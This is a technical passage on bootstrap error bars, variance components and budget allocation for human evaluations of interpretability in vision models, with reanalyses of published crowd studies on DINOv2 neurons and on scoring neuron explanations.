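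Davison and Hinkley describe the two-stage version in their 1997 textbook on the bootstrap, and it remains in use. *Two-stage nonparametric bootstrap sampling with shrinkage correction for clustered data* (Ng, Grieve and Carpenter, 2013) provides a command for the Stata statistics package that corrects for the possible overestimate by default. *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data*, a tutorial from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, has a short R function for either method. The user chooses at each level whether to draw with replacement. Whole-unit resampling uses replacement for units but not for the responses within them.

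Double counting can be harmless or even helpful when there are few units. Hesterberg was uneasy about resampling only clinics when there were few clinics with many patients each. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from resampling whole people contained the true accuracy 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for two-stage resampling. The extra noise from the two-stage version roughly offset the bootstrap's tendency to underestimate variation in small samples. With only about three texts per person, the two-stage intervals were too wide. Correcting for the small sample directly is safer than relying on two errors to cancel.

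Resampling whole units requires the individual responses, or at least every unit's score. In one case, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, had 670 generated answers to 52 prompts but no stored judgement for each answer. It calculated the interval as if there were only 52 observations, which is cautious but makes the interval wider than necessary unless all answers to a prompt get the same judgement.

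### Units and raters together

Resampling whole units misses most of the rater noise when the same people judge many units. A generally good rater raises the scores of many units together, which shifts the model score but hardly increases the differences between units.

Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap resamples units and raters separately and keeps the responses where they meet, as in the last of the four methods above. It cannot be exact, because Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. Its variance is approximately:

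- pigeonhole variance ≈ ((ν_u + 2)σ_u² + (ν_r + 2)σ_r² + 3σ_e²)/N

Owen calls this mildly conservative if ν_u and ν_r are large and σ_e² does not dominate. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the approach to more than two crossed factors.

In two-choice interpretability data, response noise is large, and the pigeonhole bootstrap triples its contribution. If the 63 raters in the running example differ by 5 points, the true standard error of the 84-unit design is 1.64 points. Resampling whole units gives about 1.51 (8% too low), while the pigeonhole bootstrap gives about 2.0 (about 20% too high). The error bars published by Zimmermann and colleagues also describe the variation of unit averages, so they are probably slightly too narrow.

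Owen suggests subtracting twice the variance obtained by resampling single responses. This lowers the pigeonhole result to about 1.6 here but can produce a negative variance in other data. It is simpler to estimate σ_r² with a mixed model and add σ_r²/R, where R is the number of raters, to the variance obtained by resampling whole units. This gives 1.64.

To compare two models judged by separate raters, a team can resample each model's data independently and calculate the difference each time. If the same raters judged both models, each resample should use the same draw of raters for both to keep the benefit of sharing them.

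### How many resamples?

The standard deviation of B resampled scores has a relative error of about 1/√(2B) if the scores are roughly normally distributed. This is 5% with 200 resamples, 2.2% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 10,000. The ends of a percentile interval are less stable because they depend on the few most extreme resamples. Each end's distance from the centre has an error of about 10% with 200 resamples and 1.4% with 10,000.

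A small number of resamples can be enough when the result is clear. Owen used ten pigeonhole resamples to check whether Netflix customers gave higher ratings on Sundays than on Tuesdays. The average gap was 0.02 stars, but it was eight times its standard deviation across the resamples. Interpretability data sets are small enough for 10,000 resamples to take seconds, so there is rarely a reason to use fewer.

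Extra resamples reduce only the simulation error. With 84 units, the estimated standard deviation still has a relative sampling error of about 8% if unit scores are normally distributed. Extra resamples also can't correct a wrong choice of what to resample.

### Intervals from few units

Percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples because the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) and because the intervals do not account for uncertainty about the standard deviation. If unit scores are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval contains the true model score about 90% of the time with ten units and 85% with five.

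A team can correct both problems by multiplying the bootstrap standard error by √(n/(n − 1)) and using the t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when n is small. In the invented data, the whole-unit standard error rises from 7.9 to 9.1 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval with four units is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends 29 points on either side of the score. Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval makes the same adjustment by taking more extreme percentiles. With ten units, it uses the 0.9th and 99.1st instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. The correction hardly matters with 84 units.

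Bootstrapping also works poorly for small samples with scores near 100%. If every answer is right, every resample scores 100% and the interval has no width. Anglin found that with 20 independent observations and a true score of 95%, percentile intervals contained the true score only 66% of the time. Her remedy is to add one right and one wrong answer to the data before resampling. For grouped data, she puts both answers in one artificial group.

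For right-or-wrong answers, Wilson's formula also works if the team replaces the number of responses with the effective number of independent responses. In the running example, 2,520 responses count as about 698 independent ones, or 678 after Anglin's correction for the limited number of groups. The 95% interval for a score of 80% is then 76.8% to 82.8%, compared with 78.4% to 81.5% if all 2,520 responses were independent.

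### Checking convergence

To check whether a score becomes more stable as they add units, researchers can draw many random subsamples of n units from the N they tested, calculate each subsample's score and plot the standard deviation of these scores against n. If every subsample consisted of new units, the standard deviation would fall in proportion to 1/√n.

Subsamples drawn without replacement converge faster because they share more and more units with the full sample. Let m_n be the average of the n drawn units, m_rest the average of the other N − n, and m_N the average of all N. Then:

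- m_N = (n/N) × m_n + (1 − n/N) × m_rest
- m_n − m_N = (1 − n/N) × (m_n − m_rest)

The drawn and remaining units are different, so if V is the variance of measured unit scores, the variance of m_n − m_rest is V/n + V/(N − n). Multiplying this by (1 − n/N)² gives the variance of a subsample's score around the full-sample score:

- variance of m_n around m_N = (V/n) × (1 − n/N)

The spread is therefore √(V/n) × √(1 − n/N). The second factor, the finite-sample correction, reaches zero when n equals N, whatever the data, because there is only one way to draw all N units.

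The table shows the formula's results for 84 units with 30 trials each. In the last column, every unit has a true score of 0.8, so the measured scores differ only because of trial noise. All values are in percentage points.

| Units drawn | Standard error with fresh units | Spread of subsamples | Spread of subsamples if unit scores differ only by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 2.17 |
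| 21 | 3.03 | 2.62 | 1.38 |
| 42 | 2.14 | 1.51 | 0.80 |
| 63 | 1.75 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 84 | 1.51 | 0 | 0 |

The standard error of a score from 63 fresh units is twice the 0.87 points that the convergence curve shows at 63 units. The curve understates the error because it measures distance from the score of the 84 tested units, which is itself uncertain by 1.51 points. The difference matters for the DINOv2 pilot by Colin and colleagues, where the largest subsamples contained 60 of the 80 units.

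A team that already has such a curve can use the spread at n = N/2 as the standard error of the full sample, since both equal √(V/N). It can also divide each point by √(1 − n/N) to get the standard error for n fresh units. For an average, the corrected points follow 1/√n apart from simulation error, so the curve adds no information beyond the standard deviation of the unit scores.

The finite-sample correction represents a real gain in precision only if N is the total number of units in the model. Even then, it reduces only the noise from the choice of units, not the trial noise.

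### Forecasting a larger study

A team can predict the error bar of a larger study by resampling with replacement and drawing more units than it tested. Drawing 252 units at a time from the 84 tested gives a standard error of about 0.87 points, which is the forecast for a study of 252 units with 30 trials each.

The team can also use the same data to predict the error bar with fewer trials per unit. It draws 252 units with replacement, then draws ten of each unit's 30 responses without replacement. The predicted error bar is 1.07 points, which matches the variance formula for 252 units with ten trials each. Drawing the responses with replacement would count some trial noise twice and give about 1.15 points.

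Resampling can't show the effect of more than 30 trials per unit, because the data contain no further responses. To estimate that effect, the team needs the variance formula, with components from an analysis of variance or a mixed model. Variance components calculated from bootstrap samples are biased. Tong and Brennan (2021) propose corrections, but tested them on normally distributed data, not on right-or-wrong answers.

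All these forecasts depend on how well the pilot measured the spread between units. With 20 pilot units, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 16%, so the forecast standard error does too.

### When to stop collecting data

A team can also let the data determine the number of units. It sets a target standard error in advance and then:

1. Puts the units in random order before testing any, so that the tested units are a random sample whenever the study stops.
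2. Tests a minimum number, such as 50.
3. Divides the standard deviation of the unit scores by √n. If raters judge many units, it squares the result, adds σ_r²/R and takes the square root.
4. Stops if the standard error has reached the target, and otherwise tests another batch.

Suppose the target standard error is 1.5 points and each unit gets ten trials. Measured scores in the running example then have a standard deviation of 17.0 points, so the study needs (17.0/1.5)², or about 129 units, before allowing for differences between raters. After the first 50 units, the standard deviation is known to within about 10%, so the forecast ranges from roughly 104 to 156 units.

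The minimum keeps the study from stopping too early just because the first few units happen to have similar scores. It also limits a bias that arises with right-or-wrong answers. High scores vary less than mid-range ones, so a lucky run of easy units can make the study stop early with a score that is too high.

The rule should depend on precision, not on whether the difference between two models has become significant. Testing for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches would produce a false alarm in about 14% of comparisons between equally interpretable models.

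### Symptoms and causes

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The error bar depends only on the total number of responses, however many units they cover | The team resampled single responses |
| The error bar is clearly wider than the standard deviation of unit scores divided by √n | Two-stage resampling counted trial noise twice, or the pigeonhole bootstrap overstated response noise |
| The convergence curve falls to zero at the full sample | The team drew subsamples without replacement |
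| The error bar changes noticeably with a new random seed | There were too few resamples |
| The interval has no width | All units have the same score, often 100% |
| A repeat with the same units and new raters falls far outside the interval | The error bar leaves out rater noise, or the task or pool of raters has changed |
| The score drifts steadily as new batches arrive | The team did not test the units in random order, or the raters changed over time |

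## A pilot that compared more units with more trials

Before comparing six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues ran a pilot to decide whether to use their budget for more units or for more trials per unit. They concluded that the number of units matters more for a model score. Other figures in their table support this conclusion, but the comparison they cite doesn't establish it, because one design used more judgements than the other. The table also suggests that adding new images helps nearly as much as adding new units.

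### What the pilot found

The team collected judgements on 80 neurons of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. It used the score from all the data, 0.5555, as its reference. It then simulated smaller studies by resampling the data 200 times per design. Some designs used fewer neurons but kept all the judgements on each one. Others kept all 80 neurons but used fewer images or fewer responses per image. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the resampled scores.

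| Design | Average score | Spread | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all judgements | 0.5586 | 0.0291 | +0.0031 |
| 30 neurons, all judgements | 0.5541 | 0.0142 | −0.0014 |
| 60 neurons, all judgements | 0.5552 | 0.0057 | −0.0003 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 1 trial | 0.5475 | 0.0376 | −0.0080 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 3 trials | 0.5484 | 0.0278 | −0.0071 |
| 80 neurons, 10 images, 1 trial each | 0.5509 | 0.0083 | −0.0046 |

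Colin and colleagues label the first three designs "breadth" and the last three "depth". They write that breadth converges quickly, with 60 neurons already within 0.006 of the reference. Depth converges more slowly, and even three trials on a single image (0.0278) are less stable than 30 neurons alone (0.0142).

However, the 30-neuron design, which uses more trials per neuron, does better than the 80-neuron design. Taken by itself, this result would be a reason to collect more trials per unit.

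The team's other argument doesn't depend on the resampling. More trials make the estimate more precise for the neurons already chosen, while more neurons make the sample more representative. Since the 80 neurons are a sample from a much larger population, only adding neurons moves the estimate towards the population's score. The argument is sound, but how much a team gains from adding neurons depends on how much neurons differ compared with the noise from images and responses, which the argument doesn't establish.

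### Why the spread falls so quickly with more neurons

The spreads are consistent with the team having drawn neurons without replacement. If the team had drawn them with replacement, multiplying each spread by √n would give roughly the standard deviation of the measured neuron scores every time. Instead, the result falls from 0.092 for 10 neurons to 0.078 for 30 and 0.044 for 60. The finite-sample correction for draws without replacement changes these figures to 0.098, 0.098 and 0.088. Each spread has a simulation error of about 5%, so the corrected figures are consistent with a standard deviation near 0.098.

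Sixty new neurons would therefore give a standard error of 0.098/√60, or about 0.013, more than twice the spread in the table. The reference has a standard error of 0.098/√80, or about 0.011, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.58. Matching the reference to within 0.006 is therefore weak evidence of matching the score of all the model's neurons.

### Separating neurons, images and responses

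The last three designs hold the neurons fixed, since also redrawing the 80 neurons with replacement would make every spread at least 0.011, and the lowest is 0.0083. The pilot must also have used a graded score, presumably the click score, because right-or-wrong answers averaging 0.5555 would give a spread of about 0.056 with one response per neuron, well above the reported 0.0376.

The paper doesn't state how many people responded to each image. Its main text mentions 10 trials per feature, but this probably means ten images, because if each image had only one response, the last design would contain the whole data set and have no spread. Three responses per image is a reasonable guess, because the pilot builds on a study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who collected three. Ten responses are also possible, because an earlier manuscript by Colin and colleagues gives identical numbers and labels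 the 0.0278 row "1 image, 10 trials".

With three responses per image, the table contains enough information to estimate the variance components. Let A be the variance of image averages around their neuron's average, and B the variance of single responses around their image's average. If the team drew without replacement, the squared spreads should be:

- 1 image, 1 trial: (A + B)/80
- 1 image, 3 trials: A/80
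- 10 images, 1 trial each: B/800

The last two lines give A = 80 × 0.0278² = 0.062 and B = 800 × 0.0083² = 0.055. These values predict a spread of 0.038 for the first design, and the paper reports 0.0376. This is good evidence that the resampling worked as described here. It doesn't show how many responses each image had, because the prediction would match equally well if each image had ten responses and the middle design used all of them.

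A and B need small corrections because they measure distances from averages of only ten images and three responses, and A also contains some response noise. The corrected components are:

- responses: σ_e² = B × 3/2 = 0.083, a standard deviation of 0.29
- images: σ_s² = A × 10/9 − σ_e²/3 = 0.041, a standard deviation of 0.20
- neurons: σ_u² = 0.098² − σ_s²/10 − σ_e²/30 = 0.0028, a standard deviation of 0.05

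Images of the same neuron therefore differed about four times as much as the neurons themselves. With ten responses per image, the standard deviation between images would be 0.25, and the standard deviation between neurons would stay the same. The estimate for neurons is rough because it is a small difference between larger numbers. Using only the 60-neuron row would lower it to about 0.03, and another 80 neurons could also change it noticeably.

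The team said it ran the pilot to get reliable estimates for single features as well as a model score. By these figures, only about 29% of the variance in measured neuron scores reflects real differences between neurons, even with 30 responses per neuron. In the running example, where units differ by 12 points, the share is 75% with the same number of trials. Most of the pilot's neurons may have been about equally hard to understand.

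### Comparing designs at similar cost

With three responses per image, the full data set would contain 80 × 10 × 3 = 2,400 responses. The next table shows how many responses each design needs, assuming the same three per image. Its last column estimates the standard error of a new study with fresh neurons, images and responses, using the components above and ignoring general differences between raters.

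| Neurons | Images per neuron | Responses per image | Total responses | Total images | Spread in the pilot | Standard error of a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 300 | 100 | 0.0291 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 900 | 300 | 0.0142 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 1,800 | 600 | 0.0057 | 0.013 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 0.0376 | 0.040 |
| 80 | 1 | 3 | 240 | 80 | 0.0278 | 0.030 |
| 80 | 10 | 1 | 800 | 800 | 0.0083 | 0.014 |

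Colin and colleagues cite a comparison between a design with 240 responses and one with 900, so the larger design does better. It would be fairer to compare the 240-response design with the one that uses ten neurons and 300 responses, and those two are nearly tied.

The best comparison in the table is between 80 neurons with ten responses each (800 in total) and 30 neurons with 30 each (900 in total). The broader design had a spread of 0.0083, against 0.0142 for the deeper one, and used slightly fewer responses. Part of this advantage is artificial, because the broader design's spread leaves out the noise from choosing neurons. In a new study, the standard errors would be about 0.014 for the broader design and 0.018 for the deeper one, so the broader design would still be more precise. If each image had ten responses, the 30-neuron design would need 3,000 responses and the case for breadth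 would be stronger.

The number of separate images explains most of this pattern. The two nearly tied designs use 80 and 100 images, while the clear winner uses 800 against 300. The same components predict what other ways of spending 2,400 responses would achieve:

| Neurons | Images per neuron | Responses per image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 30 | 0.024 |
| 80 | 10 | 3 | 0.011 |
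| 80 | 30 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 240 | 10 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |

Collecting thirty responses to a single image per neuron would be by far the worst choice. Once every response has its own image, spreading the responses over 30 times as many neurons lowers the standard error only from 0.009 to 0.007. With data like these, a team could gain most of the available precision with the same neurons by showing a new image in every trial.

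This matters if each added unit takes a lot of preparation. The variance within neurons is about 44 times the variance between them, compared with 10 times in the running example. If preparing a unit used as much of the budget as one response, the best design would have six or seven trials per unit, each with a new image. With one trial per unit, the standard error would be about 24% higher. The click task does require preparation, because every feature needs a synthetic image and nine heatmaps. Colin and colleagues don't report how much computing time these took. Each new query image also needs its own heatmap, so extra trials require some preparation too.

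### Weaknesses of the pilot

The average scores contain an unexplained shift. All three designs with fewer trials averaged below the reference, by 0.0046 to 0.0080. The standard error of an average over 200 resamples is the spread divided by √200, which is only 0.0006 for the design with ten images. That design's average is nearly eight standard errors below the reference, and the other two are three to four standard errors below it. The averages for the designs with fewer neurons are all within two standard errors of the reference.

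Selecting judgements at random shouldn't lower their average, and the paper gives no reason for the shift. One possible cause is that images with high scores had more responses, which would give them more weight in the reference than in a design that takes one response per image. The shift is smaller than the reference's standard error, but the simulated studies may differ from the full study in more than size.

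The pilot also covered only one model, so it couldn't show how the split affects a comparison between models. According to the appendix, it tested neurons, whereas the main study tested features from sparse autoencoders, which can behave quite differently. DINOv2's neurons scored 0.56, but its features had a median score of 0.71 in the main study. Some of this gap may come from using a median or from how the team chose the features.

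If features differ from one another more than neurons do, testing more units is more valuable than the pilot suggests. The main study's data could show whether they do, because many features appeared in several trials with different images. A mixed model with terms for features, images and raters would estimate the variance between features directly. In the earlier manuscript, the team promised to release the responses after publication.

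### The main study

The main study compared two vision transformers that learned to classify labelled images (ViT-S and ViT-B) with four general-purpose models. Two of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3, learned from images alone, and the other two, CLIP and SigLIP, learned from images paired with text. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each model and then chose features in four steps:

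1. It drew one photograph from each of 559 broad classes that cover the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.
2. It trained a simple classifier on each model's output and calculated how much each feature contributed to the classification of each photograph. The measure multiplies the feature's activation by the classifier's sensitivity to it.
3. It excluded features that fire on more than 10% of image patches, the small squares into which a transformer divides a picture. This removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per model.
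4. It kept the three features that contributed most to the classification of each photograph.

This gave 559 × 3 = 1,677 click trials per model. All six models shared the same photographs, so the comparison was between features with similar functions. Random sampling might have compared one model's texture features with another's object features. Sharing photographs also means that the effect of a photograph that is hard for every model partly cancels in the difference between two models.

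The same feature could be among the top three for several photographs, so there were fewer than 1,677 distinct features. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Distinct features | Share of the autoencoder's features | Planned trials per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1,012 | 26% | 1.7 |
| ViT-B | 1,305 | 17% | 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | 1,119 | 15% | 1.5 |
| DINOv3 | 1,018 | 13% | 1.6 |
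| CLIP | 545 | 7% | 3.1 |
| SigLIP | 896 | 12% | 1.9 |

Zimmermann and colleagues had tested 84 units per model, so this design covered between 6 and 16 times as many.

About 440 people took part in the click and description tasks for $2.95 each, and the team analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed its checks. Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* reports 228 raters in the click task for the same six models, which leaves 149 for the descriptions. Descriptions made up 4,470 of the responses, so the click task had about 8,900, or nearly 1,500 per model.

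With the pilot's variance components, that many clicks would give a standard error of about 0.009 for a model's average. The pilot's was 0.011 with 2,400 responses. But only about 38 raters judged each model, and if raters differ by 5 points, the main study's standard error rises to about 0.012.

### What the model score represents

The team chose features by importance, so the score measures how well people can locate the features behind a typical ImageNet classification. This may be more useful for understanding a model's decisions than the average over every feature in the dictionary. Weighting the results can't recover that average, because a feature that never reaches the top three for any photograph can't be selected.

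Reuse also gives some features more weight. Suppose one feature is important for ten photographs and scores 0.9, while ten other features are important for one photograph each and score 0.6. The average over the 20 trials is 0.75, but the average over the 11 features is 0.63. Both are legitimate scores, but the first weights each feature by its number of trials, while the second weights all features equally. The choice could affect CLIP more than ViT-B, because CLIP's features appeared in more than twice as many trials on average. A team could report both averages to show whether the ranking of models depends on the weighting.

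Importance appears to be related to interpretability. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the same 1,677-trial design to compare DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to match human similarity judgements. A feature's rank among the top three significantly affected its click score (p < 0.001), so selecting only the top feature, or the top ten, could have produced different model scores.

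Their analysis also shows how much shared raters and images can matter. In a mixed model with terms for both, the gap between DINOv2 (a median of 71.2%) and DINOv3 (78.1%) was not significant. The six-model study used rank tests that treat scores as independent, and some of the gaps it reports as significant are only about 6 points. A mixed model would be a useful check on those results.

Neither analysis appears to account for repeated trials on the same feature. With the pilot's components, three trials per feature would increase the variance of CLIP's score by only about 5%. If features differed by 12 points, the increase would be about 22%, and larger still if most of the repeated trials were on a few features.

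The paper shows examples of features that people could locate but not describe, and of features they could describe but not locate. These examples illustrate the two measures, but with so few clicks per feature, a single lucky or unlucky click may have put a feature in the wrong group.

### Description agreement needs several responses

In the second task, raters saw the same explanation of a feature but described it in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team scored the descriptions in two ways that require different numbers of responses per feature.

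Plausibility measures whether a description fits the images. The team cropped nine images to the area where the feature fired most strongly, then used CLIP to calculate how similar the description was to each crop. A plausibility score needs only one description, so a team can collect one per feature and test as many features as possible.

Agreement measures how similarly different people describe a feature. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between all pairs of the feature's descriptions. A feature with only one description has no agreement score. With k descriptions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so a third description raises the number of pairs from one to three.

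The team therefore chose fewer features and more responses for each. It divided each model's features into ten groups by click score and drew about 30 from each group, giving roughly 300 features and 900 planned descriptions per model. It analysed 4,470 descriptions, or about 745 per model and 2.5 per feature.

An invented example shows why three is a sensible number. Suppose the true agreement scores of features have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the similarity of a single pair varies around its feature's score with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the pairs are independent, 900 descriptions give these results:

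| Descriptions per feature | Features | Pairs | Standard error of the average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0 | No score possible |
| 2 | 450 | 450 | 0.0118 |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 0.0109 |
| 5 | 180 | 1,800 | 0.0121 |

Pairs that share a description are not fully independent, because one odd description lowers the similarity of every pair that includes it. This weakens the case for a third description and could make two per feature the better choice. A team that wants to identify individual features that people disagree on would need more than three, because two or three descriptions may match or differ by chance.

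## Getting more information from each judgement

A budget also goes further if each judgement carries more information. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a crowd study of text explanations, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by choosing which images to show raters and weighting the answers by how often raters make mistakes. Automatic scores can help too, as long as people check them.

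### Scoring a text explanation

Some methods describe a neuron in words, such as "lizard". Researchers usually test the description by showing raters the images that make the neuron fire most strongly and asking whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the described concept. If a neuron fires only for lizards, the description "animal" gets a perfect score, although the neuron doesn't fire for most animals.

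Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all images. For image i, let a_i be the activation, and let c_i be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. Subtracting each quantity's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives ā_i and c̄_i. The correlation is then an average over all images:

- ρ = average of ā_i × c̄_i

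The activations can be computed, but people have to label the images, and the study used all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Raters were paid 5 cents to pick out the images that contained the concept from a set of 15, and Amazon charged a fee of 1 cent per set. Each judgement therefore cost 0.4 cents, and three judgements on every image would have cost $600 for one explanation of one neuron.

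### Choosing images by importance sampling

A random subset of images works badly because most concepts are rare. A typical ImageNet class makes up 50 validation images, or one in every thousand. A random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none of them, in which case the team can't calculate a correlation.

Importance sampling draws informative images more often and gives them less weight in the average. If p_i is an image's chance under uniform sampling and q_i its actual chance, each draw counts with weight p_i/q_i. The expected result stays the same, whatever chances the team chooses, provided that no image that matters has a chance of zero. The variance is lowest when the chances are proportional to the size of each image's contribution:

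- q_i ∝ |ā_i × c̄_i|

For example, if a neuron described as "dog" fires equally strongly for two dogs and two cats in a set of 100 images and not at all for the other 96, the true correlation is 0.70.

| Images | Number | Contribution of each | Ideal chance of drawing each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 2 | 34.3 | 47.1% | 0.021 |
| Cats | 2 | −0.70 | 0.96% | 1.04 |
| Others | 96 | 0.029 | 0.04% | 25 |

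After weighting, a dog image or one of the other images contributes 0.73, and a cat image contributes −0.73. If the means and standard deviations are known, ten such draws give an estimate of the correlation with a standard error of 0.06, compared with 1.5 for ten uniform draws. An error of 1.5 makes the estimate useless, because a correlation can't exceed 1.

The ideal sampling chances depend on labels that the raters have not yet provided, so Oikarinen and colleagues estimated those labels with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They tested the method on ResNet-50 neurons, first in a simulation with ImageNet's own labels and then with real raters on five neurons. In both tests, it needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

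A poor guide can make the estimate unstable. In the example, suppose SigLIP misses a dog in one of the 96 images for which the neuron doesn't fire. If the team drew that image, it would contribute about −30 because of its weight of 25. The revised version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), makes 20% of the draws uniformly at random. Each image then has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight exceeds 5.

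The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* also shows that guided sampling helps more when the guide recognises a neuron's concept well. With 180 images per neuron, the average error in the estimated correlation was 68% for uniform sampling and 9% for guided sampling among the neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised best, which were about half of the 2,048. Among neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised hardly better than chance, the error was 27% for both methods. A team without a suitable guide can use the activations alone, drawing images in proportion to the square of ā_i. This was less accurate than using SigLIP but much more accurate than uniform sampling.

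### Pooling raters with Bayes' rule

Rater mistakes also do more damage when a concept is rare. Raters in the first test were wrong on about 13% of images. If one of them labelled all 50,000 images for a concept present in 50, the labels would include about 44 correct detections and 6,500 false ones. Assuming the mistakes are unrelated to the neuron's activation, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.035, and labelling more images would not correct this.

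Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that the concept is really present. Let π be the probability before anyone has looked at the image, η the raters' error rate, and m the number of raters, of whom y answered yes. The label is then a probability rather than a vote:

- probability = π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) / [π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) + (1 − π)η^y(1 − η)^(m−y)]

Suppose π is 1%, η is 13% and both of two raters answer yes. The probability that the concept is present is then (0.01 × 0.87²)/(0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 31%, but a majority vote would record it as present. If the raters disagree, their answers cancel and the probability stays at 1%, whereas averaging them would give a label of 0.5.

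The starting probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives an image a 60% chance of containing the concept, a single yes raises that to 91%. With SigLIP's probabilities, the method needed about a fifth as many ratings as averaging or majority voting to reach the same accuracy. With a starting probability of 1% for every image, it did about as well as majority voting, or slightly better when there were many ratings.

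The source of the starting probability also affected how many raters each image needed. At most budgets, one rater per image was best with SigLIP's probabilities, and two were best with the uniform value. SigLIP's probabilities seem to provide some of the information a second rater would, which leaves money for more images. At the planned budget, one and two raters were almost equally accurate with SigLIP's probabilities, so the team chose two to get good results with both methods.

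### The 720-dollar study and its revision

The main study compared five methods of explaining neurons on 100 random neurons from each of two models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, which gave 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. Two raters judged each of the 90 images for a pair. This cost 72 cents per pair, or $720 in total.

The revised version, published at the computer vision conference CVPR, repeats the study with more ratings and makes smaller claims about savings.

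| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Test with real raters | 5 neurons, 300 images each | 10 neurons, 600 images each |
| Rater error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Fewer images, thanks to importance sampling | About 30 times | About 13 times |
| Fewer ratings, thanks to Bayesian pooling | About 5 times | About 3 times |
| Combined saving | About 150 times | About 40 times |
| Images per neuron × raters per image | 90 × 2 | 180 × 3 |
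| Expected error with SigLIP's probabilities | 12% | 20% |
| Expected error with a uniform probability | 16% | 25% |
| Cost of 1,000 pairs | $720 | $2,160 |

A workshop poster by Oikarinen and colleagues reports a combined saving of about 60 times, which falls between the two published values. A team planning a new study should use the later published figures because they come from a larger test. Those figures show a higher expected error than the first version, even with three times as many ratings.

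The higher error rate also helps explain the use of a third rater. At an error rate of 13%, two yes answers multiply the odds that the concept is present by (0.87/0.13)², or 45. At 23%, two yes answers multiply the odds by only 11, and three multiply them by 38. In the revised test, the best number of raters per image also rises with the budget.

Better raters could also save money. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40 for the crowd workers in the revised test and 0.77 for three of the researchers on the same neurons. In the main study it was lower, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. The test used neurons with clear concepts, so its 23% error rate may understate the rate in the main study, although kappa also depends on how common the concepts are. Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg combine expert and crowd-sourced labels in *Efficient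 Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (2026), and have used the method to evaluate models at Meta.

In both versions, a method called Linear Explanations came first, but its lead depends on SigLIP. In the revised study, its average correlation for ViT-B-16 was 0.245 with SigLIP's probabilities, compared with 0.157 for the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect. With a uniform probability, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, and the difference was not significant for either network. The tested version of Linear Explanations learns its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, so using SigLIP in the scoring may favour it. Linear Explanations still came first when SigLIP 2 replaced SigLIP, but the two models are closely related, so this does not rule out such an advantage.

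### Would more neurons have been better?

The published standard errors suggest that the study should have tested more neurons with fewer images each. For Linear Explanations on ResNet-50, the first version reports an average score of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.010 across 100 neurons, so the measured scores had a standard deviation of 0.010 × √100 = 0.10.

Most of this spread seems to come from real differences between neurons. An expected error of 12% on a correlation of 0.21 is 0.025. For normally distributed errors, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average error, or 0.032 here. Subtracting the noise variance from the measured variance leaves a variance of 0.10² − 0.032² = 0.009 between neurons. Halving the number of images would double the noise variance to 0.002, so 200 neurons with 45 images each would give a standard error of √((0.009 + 0.002)/200), or about 0.0074.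 The next table repeats this calculation for both networks and both versions.

| Version and network | Published standard error, 100 neurons | Estimate for 200 neurons with half the images |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, ResNet-50 | 0.010 | 0.0074 |
| 2025, ViT-B-16 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| 2026, ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.0065 |
| 2026, ViT-B-16 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

These estimates are rough because the expected errors are based on a few neurons with clear concepts. If the noise in the main study was larger, the gain from more neurons would be smaller. But under the two-level variance formula, the broader design would still be at least as precise as the narrower one.

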